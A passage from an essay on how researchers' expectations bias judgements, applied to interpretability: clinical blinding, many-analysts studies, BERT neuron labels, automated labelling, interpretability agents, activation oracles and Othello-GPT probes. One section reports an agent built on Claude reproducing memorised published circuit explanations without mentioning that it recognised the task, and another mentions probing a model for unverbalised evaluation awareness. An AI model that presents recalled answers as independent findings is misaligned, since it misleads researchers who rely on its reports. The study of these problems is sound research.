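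| Between trials, side effects | Subjective only | Odds ratio multiplied by 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) |

One possible explanation is that the between-trial studies include outcomes that leave no room for judgement. An assessor's hopes can hardly affect a count of deaths, so combining deaths with pain scores would dilute any bias. This may well explain part of the result in the fourth row, but it can't explain all of it, because Moustgaard and colleagues separated the types of outcome, and the study of side effects found no sign of bias even for subjective ones.

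The 2012 review also provides only weak evidence that observer bias is greater when outcomes are more subjective. Trials with clearly subjective outcomes had a pooled ratio of 0.55, against 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, a difference in the expected direction. But the association across trials was not statistically significant (P = 0.27), and the review included no clearly objective outcomes. The review of scale outcomes showed the same pattern, again without statistical significance.

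More importantly, the studies compare different things. When two assessors judge the same patients, the treatment, the hospital and the severity of the illness are the same for both. Trials that use blinded assessors can differ from trials that don't in all these respects, and in how carefully researchers ran them. Such differences could hide a real effect of blinding or create a false one. However, 15 of the 21 trials with two sets of assessors studied surgery or another procedure, so their average may not hold for medicine generally.

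Averaging across many trials can also conceal bias. If some assessors favour a new treatment and others distrust it, their errors partly cancel, even though the results of individual trials remain wrong.

*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, makes the conflict look smaller. It pooled 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found, with low certainty, that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits. Its within-trial comparisons showed, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits.

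The within-trial evidence is more relevant to feature labels, where we want to know whether someone would have read the same snippets differently without knowing the expected answer. MetaBLIND is more relevant to how much blinding would change a whole literature on average. Its result is a reason not to assume that every unblinded label is badly wrong, but Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard.

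### Teams with the same data

An assessor makes fewer decisions than a researcher, who also chooses what to measure, what to leave out and which analysis to run. In a many-analysts study, organisers give several teams the same data and question and compare their answers.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, and their ratings agreed closely (correlation 0.92).

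The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

Silberzahn and colleagues surveyed the analysts' beliefs at several stages of the project, and prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in results, so the study does not prove that analysts find what they expect. Neither expertise nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis readily explained the differences either. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and attributed the differences mainly to an unclear research question, which teams had interpreted differently.

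In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and many co-authors (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers again varied widely, and Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' prior beliefs and expectations "barely predicted" them. More than 95% of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained even after the organisers had coded every decision they could identify in each team's work. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses that the study treated as one, because the data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from pensions to housing.

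### Disagreement is not the same as bias

Disagreement shows that a question leaves room for choice. It doesn't show what fills that room. Suppose that team $i$ reports

$$y_i = \mu + \beta p_i + e_i$$

where $p_i$ is the strength and direction of its prior belief (zero for a team with no leaning), $\beta$ is how far belief pulls the result, and $e_i$ is everything else, such as habits of training, how the team understood the question, and mistakes. If belief is unrelated to everything else, the variance of the results is

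$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

Results can vary widely even when $\beta$ is zero, and the red card study may be close to that case. Belief can also affect results while explaining little of their variance. Suppose the results have a standard deviation of 10 and belief contributes a standard deviation of 2. Belief then accounts for only 4% of the variance, so "barely predicted" would be a good description. But two teams whose beliefs are four standard deviations apart would differ by 8 points on average because of those beliefs.

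These studies also can't detect a prior that every team shares, because it adds nothing to the spread between teams, like the shared error in Cattell's argument.

Estimating $\beta$ is hard when nobody has assigned the beliefs. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, tried to do so with the immigration data, which included 1,253 estimates from 158 researchers in 71 teams. Before the analysis, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau argued that the 2022 analysis had missed the effect of ideology because it held constant the teams' choices of statistical model. If researchers' politics influence which model they choose, and the model influences the result, then comparing only teams with the same model removes the effect being studied.

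Without those controls, but with adjustments for discipline, skill, experience and team size, pro-immigration teams reported estimates 0.085 points higher than anti-immigration teams, which is the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted results. Five decisions together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They included whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly net migration, and whether to combine the survey questions into one score. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of decisions with the most negative average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the 71 teams used 58 different combinations, and when few teams use a combination, its average largely repeats their own results.

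Borjas and Breznau suggest this can happen fairly innocently, because analysis takes time and researchers may stop looking once they have a result that makes an appealing story. Borjas and Breznau couldn't check this, because nobody had recorded which analyses the teams tried and dropped. Researchers labeling features could likewise stop looking sooner when they find a label they had hoped for.

The finding may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded the teams' disciplines. The coding left four teams, with 80 estimates between them, each alone in a category. The statistical model gives each category its own baseline, which absorbs the result of a team that is alone in its category. These four teams, whose results contradicted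 the ideology hypothesis, therefore effectively dropped out of the comparison. With different coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

The commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. The unadjusted averages were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a small gap. An adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden relationship, but researchers then have to explain why the relationship didn't appear before they adjusted for discipline.

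In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that the charge of a coding error was false and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. They found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of P < 0.10, while Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84. The results differ because the two pairs disagreed about which models were worth including, so running many models did not remove the influence of the researchers' judgement.

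This result is weak evidence because it depends on how one codes four of the 71 teams, and only nine teams were anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau had called their own evidence exploratory. So many-analysts studies give strong evidence that competent people reach different answers from the same data, but so far only weak evidence that their prior beliefs are the reason.

### What carries over to reading features

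Applying these results to feature labels is an inference, because none of the observers was interpreting a neural network. Expectations are most likely to affect a judgement when it is subjective, the material is ambiguous and the observer knows which answer is expected. The evidence for these three conditions is uneven. The within-trial comparisons directly support the claim that knowing the expected answer matters. The evidence on ambiguity comes mainly from the forensic research and Brewer and Lambert's review. In the medical data, the effect of subjectivity is in the expected direction but statistically uncertain.

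By this reasoning, someone labelling a feature is at risk of bias when, for example, the snippets fit both "politeness" and "formal letters" and the team is studying politeness. The risk is greater if the same person chose the feature, wrote the test prompts and decides whether the label has passed. There is no good basis for estimating the size of this risk, because neither the 36% from medicine nor the null result from MetaBLIND has an obvious equivalent in interpretability.

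Comparisons between methods may be more vulnerable to a researcher's expectations than single labels are, because a few lenient verdicts can greatly change the difference between two methods. Suppose a blinded reader finds 60 of 100 features from a new method interpretable and 55 of 100 from an old one. A second reader, who knows which method produced each feature, gives the new method the benefit of the doubt on six more features and reports 66 against 55. The new method's lead grows from 5 features to 11, although the two readers agree on 97% of the features. Hiding the method from the reader takes little effort, and some researchers already do this when people rate features.

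Blinding the reader does not address choices made earlier, such as which layer to study or which features to show. Those choices resemble the ones in the many-analysts studies, and pre-registration is a more natural remedy for them. Two readers can also disagree about a feature without having different priors. One may be describing the texts that activate it and the other its effect on the output, so they are answering different questions, as many of the red card teams apparently were.

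## One neuron with several labels

Two careful readers can agree on a label and both be wrong because they have read the same unrepresentative texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this happens with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The mistake is still easy to make, though we can infer little about current systems from the paper's figures, because BERT is old and very small and the paper studied neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features.

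### What neuron 221 responds to

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took 768 numbers from BERT's final layer that together summarize the sentence, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They then read the ten sentences in a collection that most activated a given neuron.

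The top sentences for neuron 221 changed with the text collection, although the model stayed the same. Those from Quora asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean, so "song titles" would have been a reasonable label. Those from one of the Wikipedia collections opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In those from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

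To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), or random sentences. Two of them read each set and noted any pattern that at least three sentences shared. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the set had been chosen.

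| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's activation | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The readers didn't know which sets were random, so their hopes can't easily explain the gap between 80% and 14%. The top sentences did have something in common. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections, so a label that fit the ten sentences could still be wrong about the neuron. Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that the network itself uses that unit.

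Readers differed in how many patterns they found. A set could contain several patterns, and one reader found 23 in 40 sets while another found 40 in 25. They read different sets, which may explain some of the difference, but Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed part of the illusion to readers seeing patterns that weren't there.

They traced the rest to the way BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy different regions of activation space, and a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often alike. Similarly, the ten easternmost houses in a town will probably be in one neighbourhood and look alike. They might all be bungalows, but "east" doesn't mean "bungalow", and the easternmost houses in the next town may be farmhouses.

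Some neurons kept a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, such a trend appeared in 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, against 1.7% expected by chance. It appeared in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. So a neuron can have a general meaning, but someone reading ten sentences from one collection may not see it.

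Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Adding readers would not have helped much, because the choice of dataset introduces a constant error, in Cattell's sense, that is shared by everyone who reads the same sentences.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

A label can also fail within a single collection of texts. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 texts, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all apologies, so a reader labels it "apologies". Among the texts that activate it less strongly, a smaller share are apologies.

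| Activation | Texts | Apologies | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 500 | All |
| Middling | 4,500 | 1,500 | A third |
| Weak | 5,000 | 500 | A tenth |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 | A quarter |

The other 7,500 texts might be thank-you notes and polite requests, in which case "polite language" would be a better label.

The reader now tests the label by collecting apologies and checking whether the feature is active on them. Suppose it is active on 2,500 of 3,000 apologies, or 83%. The label has now passed two checks, but neither could have turned up a thank-you note, because the reader looked for apologies. Reading five texts from the middle range would probably have exposed the problem, since the chance that all five are apologies is $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4%.

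Recall and precision distinguish these checks. *Recall* is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label, 25% in this example. *Precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, 83% here. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that perhaps the most common human test, in which raters see strongly activating inputs and judge whether the label fits, measures only recall. Because the test uses only strongly activating inputs, where the label fits best, it would give a recall of 100% in this example.

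Automated labelling can hide the problem in the same way. Paulo and colleagues noted that labels written from only the top-activating examples are narrow, and that researchers would miss this if they also scored the labels only on such examples.

Precision can be poor too. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They gave a language model 15 activating texts for each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. The model didn't see the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. In an autoencoder with about a million features, they found 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

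When a new text failed to activate a feature, it was usually similar enough to the feature's real examples to be a fair test. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of 62 such texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, against 83% of texts that had activated the feature. One known cause of these failures is that a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a "mathematics" feature can be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature is active.

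Still, about 94% of the highly rated features were active on more than half of the new texts, so this is a problem for a minority of labels. The true share of problem labels could be higher, because the filters excluded 79% of features at this dictionary size, removing those that are rare or need a long context. Average sensitivity also fell in larger dictionaries, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

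The obvious remedy is to test labels across the whole activation range, but this is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check every image in a dataset against one label for one neuron would cost about $600. The study's raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 other images.

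*Beyond Top Activations*, the paper's 2026 version for the computer vision conference CVPR, selects the most informative images and combines ratings in a way that allows for mistakes. A cheap model predicts which images contain the concept. The researchers use that prediction and the neuron's activation to show raters mostly images where their answers are likely to affect the result, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This reduced the cost about fortyfold. In the 2025 version, the best labels for image neurons were weighted combinations such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which did better than recent labels written by language models, so some neurons may need several labels at once.

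### A language model as the labeller

Astronomers reduced the personal equation by using chronographs, and a language model might seem to offer the same for labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron is strongly active, along with the activation at each token, and writes a label. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the label and some text, and predicts the activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the real ones $a$:

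$$\text{score} = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{a}, a)$$

A label that allows perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a more demanding test from the same work, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI mostly used the correlation.

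Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model write sentences containing words that each label covers, and searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels did contain information about their neurons, because labels paired with random neurons had almost no predictive value. GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so it did not identify the better labels. However, a strong correlation would have been hard to find because every label scored between 0.8 and 1.

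Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score so well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score uses ten texts, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", which fits the label. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is false. This is much the same problem as in the apologies example, but here no human was involved.

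They also tested whether the labels could predict the effect of an intervention. For most tasks, changing the neurons whose labels best matched a concept had about as much effect as changing random neurons. Neurons the team chose by measuring activations on the relevant words had much more effect, so the labels had lost useful information. But the team never found a single neuron that could control the model's behaviour, so neurons may have been the wrong thing to label.

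Later scoring methods avoid some of these problems. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 texts that activate the feature, with ten from each tenth of its activation range, and on 100 texts that don't. They also found features that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description covered the texts that activated it.

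### The labelling model's own habits

Labels written by language models also have recurring flaws, and the best documented is vagueness. More than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether a label like "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI found that a labelling model wrote vaguer labels when prompted to reason step by step. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the prompts they used to generate new texts, the texts became less likely to activate the feature. They suspected that the labels were too general.

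Vague labels are hard to prove wrong, so a scoring system can easily reward them even when they are not very informative. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes how one label can fit many different features, the reverse of what happened with BERT's neuron 221. An accurate label may therefore not identify the feature it belongs to. The paper also cites evidence that automated scores are about as high for features from networks with random weights as for features from trained networks.

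Kim and colleagues list two other failures. Labelling models may miss patterns in the form of the words, such as a shared ending, or in the context, such as topic or tone. Their tool compares labels from three models. Because those models may share a bias, it also checks the labels with several scoring methods. A person then makes the final judgement on a sample, bringing whatever theories they hold, and a classifier extends those judgements to the remaining features.

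### Agents that know the published answer

Unlike labelling models, interpretability agents choose their own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one using Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six circuits that researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its account. GPT-5 then judged whether the final account matched the published explanation.

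The agent often agreed with the human experts, and so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. One possible reason is that Claude had already memorized some of the answers. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the team asked about this circuit, Claude listed its components and their published functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude guessed something close to the published account without running any experiments.

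This was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled values. An agent using only memory would have performed equally well with any amount of noise. Performance fell substantially once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level, performance hardly changed. The agent may have been relying on memory, or it may still have detected the real results despite the noise.

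An agent can therefore inherit its field's prior theories from its training data. If a published explanation is wrong, the agent may repeat it, and the repetition will look like independent confirmation. Newer models may reason better from the evidence, but their training data probably also includes more of the literature.

Published explanations can be wrong, or at least too simple. One of the six circuits includes an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that researchers had described as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this description. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An evaluation that treated the published label as correct would have penalized the agent for noticing this discrepancy.

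They suggest a partial alternative that doesn't depend on anyone's description. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Groupings by human experts did better on this test than random groupings for all five circuits tested, so the experts had found some structure. But the test only checks whether components belong together, so someone still has to say what they do.

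### Models trained to describe activations

Another approach uses neither the snippets nor a human reader. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations taken from the original. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt, ask a question in ordinary English and get a written answer.

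*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that when one language model describes another's activations, the descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. For instance, if an activation encodes the name of a city, the describing model could add the country from its own knowledge, whether or not the target model had represented it. This is close to James's psychologist's fallacy, with the describing model in the role of the psychologist.

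Vagueness is also a problem for oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists it, along with made-up answers, among the main faults of current oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles' answers also come with no indication of how certain they are. Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the training, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

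Fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. So if an oracle doesn't mention deception, for example, that is not good evidence that the activations contain nothing about it.

A researcher's theory can enter through the question they ask. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They put the two options in both orders and averaged the results, because the oracle might favour whichever came last. Averaging addresses the effect of order, but the question still assumes that the model has a belief about its situation and that these are the two possibilities. If the model represents something else,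 such as how formal the request is, the oracle's answer cannot show this because it must be one of the two words.

### The case for automated labels

Automated labeling is still easier to repeat than human labeling. A team can save the prompt, the snippets and the model version, and anyone with access to them can run the process again. The answers may vary, as they did for Haklay and colleagues' agent, but researchers can measure the variation by running the process many times. They can't do this with a person, who would remember earlier attempts at the same snippets.

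Model-written labels are also cheap. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using an open model, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. Quality no longer seems to be a strong objection. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, but Paulo and colleagues later found that labels from two newer models scored about as well as human ones. That comparison used few human labels, though. In EleutherAI's early version of it, one researcher labelled 35 features.

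The low cost of automated labelling makes it practical to look for evidence against a label. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for counterexamples to its own labels, checked the neuron's activations on them and revised the labels. This raised the scores. Someone who had labelled the apologies feature could ask a model for polite texts that contain no apology and check whether the feature activates on them.

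Using a model to label neurons helps reduce the personal equation mainly because the team can give it snippets without saying what they hope to find. A researcher who has spent months looking for deception can't read the same snippets without that in mind. The team's expectations may still have affected which features and snippets they gave the model, and its labels also reflect its own tendencies and the published work it was trained on.

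Researchers could also measure the effect of expectation by giving a labelling model the same snippets with and without a sentence about what the team expects, then comparing the labels across thousands of features. Rosenthal and Fode had only twelve students, and the many-analysts studies couldn't assign beliefs to their analysts. The result would apply only to that labelling model, since people might be more or less suggestible.

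## The Othello board and the choice of categories

A researcher who trains a probe has to choose the categories before measuring anything, so a prior theory can enter earlier than it does when someone reads snippets and writes a label. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model that makes legal moves in the board game Othello. Two teams probed this network for the state of the board. One team classified the squares by disc colour, the other by whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, and they reached different conclusions about how the network stores the board.

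### A model that saw only lists of moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no rules or board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games,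 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error rate of linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has a small hidden layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On the untrained network it was wrong about 25% of the time, so its extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the low error rate on the trained network.

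The linear result is even weaker than it looks, because the probes had learned very little about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty, and empty squares are easy to tell from occupied ones because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that distinguished empty from occupied squares perfectly but guessed colour at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". They also showed that the network used this representation, by adjusting the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment.

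### Describing discs by their owner

The conclusion was awkward for interpretability because many of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, treat features as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes starting with the belief that networks store features this way. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from simpler features that the network stored as directions.

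The clue came from one neuron, which was active when D1 was white and E2 black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 white on even-numbered moves. The two patterns are the same if we describe each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda trained separate linear probes on black's turns and white's turns, and the probes were almost always right.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested the idea more thoroughly on the network Li and colleagues had released. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

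| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Here "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. The two linear probes have the same form and the same number of weights and differ only in their labels, so the better one's advantage did not come from extra flexibility.

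To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 they report for the older method, so the error counts don't favour either description. But the older method adjusts activations repeatedly until a complicated probe gives the desired answer, so it could more easily push the network into a state it would never normally enter. The team also found evidence for the "mine" and "yours" description that doesn't depend on the probe: some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

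### One square over the first few moves

The opening of a game shows why a simple code can look complicated. The board starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Suppose the network stores one number $s$ for D4, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

Black plays C5, which traps D5 against E5. White replies with C4, which traps D4 against E4.

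| Position | Player to move | Disc on D4 | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Black | +1 |
| After black plays C5 | White | Black | −1 |
| After white plays C4 | Black | White | −1 |

Each value of $s$ can occur with either colour of disc. Black's move changes $s$ without flipping the disc on D4. White's move then flips that disc to white, and $s$ stays the same. If black now plays B3, which flips only the disc on C4, D4 stays white and $s$ returns to +1.

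Telling the probe whose turn it is doesn't help. Let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then the product $st$, with +1 for black, but a linear probe can only compute a sum such as

$$as + bt + k$$

which would have to be positive whenever the disc is black and negative whenever it is white. The two black cases require $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$, and adding them gives $k > 0$. The two white cases require $-a + b + k < 0$ and $a - b + k < 0$, and adding those gives $k < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four.

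A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, and Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned to. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" only needs the sign of $s$.

### What the categories changed

Linear probes for black and white do perform badly on this network. Nanda and colleagues got much the same result when they tried them, and wrote that their findings do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. The mistake was to conclude from this result that the network has no linear code for the board. The researchers misinterpreted a correct measurement because of the categories they used, and a different hypothesis corrected the mistake. Nanda and colleagues took the case to illustrate the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

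Everyone here had the words "mine" and "yours", so James's warning that people overlook what they have no word for does not apply. Black and white are what a person sees on the board. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so ownership is the more useful distinction for its task.

The correction came about five months after the original paper, and there is no evidence that stubbornness delayed it. Li and colleagues had published their model, data and code, and several of them commented on Nanda's draft. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers. Nanda had heard that Wattenberg, in an earlier discussion with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, expected a truly nonlinear representation, and that Olah had pre-registered the opposite prediction. If so, Wattenberg helped publish the evidence against his own view.

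The correction also came from a prior theory. Nanda wanted the linear account to be true, and wrote that he was glad not to have to abandon it. This fits Jung's view that a preconception can help someone see what is really there. But the theory that networks use linear codes is hard to refute, because anyone who believes it can blame a failed linear probe on the wrong categories and try others. Here the successful categories came from a neuron's behaviour rather than a long search, and they then passed tests on new games and interventions. The same accuracy would be much less convincing after hundreds of attempts at relabelling.

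There isn't always one right set of categories. Whether a representation is linear depends on which quantity we take it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with how well the board can be predicted without the network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers using only a record of which player had placed each disc, without any later changes of colour. These classifiers identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on the network's activations was 74% accurate. That probe therefore gave no evidence that the network kept track of trapped discs. For "mine", "yours" and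 "empty", accuracy was 81% without the network and 99% with it, which is strong evidence that the network did keep track of them.

### How the network works out the board

A probe can locate the board without explaining how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on LessWrong in 2024, found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule fails when B4 or C4 already belongs to the other player, and later layers correct the mistake.

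The report also identified 610 neurons that respond almost exclusively to patterns that make a particular move legal. It concluded that the network probably has only a collection of such rules, though the evidence could not rule out a general algorithm. A commenter objected that a program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if a machine ran them all at once. A short description might generate all the rules, in which case one could say the network has an algorithm.

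Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern. The probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe some, but not all, of what the neurons contribute.

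The questions in the decision trees were about "mine", "yours" and "empty", the latest move, and which discs had just changed colour. A neuron that fits no short rule in these terms might fit a longer rule, or a short one in other terms. So the proportion of rule-based neurons, about 45% in this layer, depends partly on the terms Singh and colleagues chose for the trees.

The network also doesn't always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. There are fewer empty squares by then, and more of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably combines several methods.

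### Whether "world model" is also a reading

Later experiments have replicated the basic finding many times. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear representations of the board in other Othello models and showed that editing them at certain layers changed the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy.

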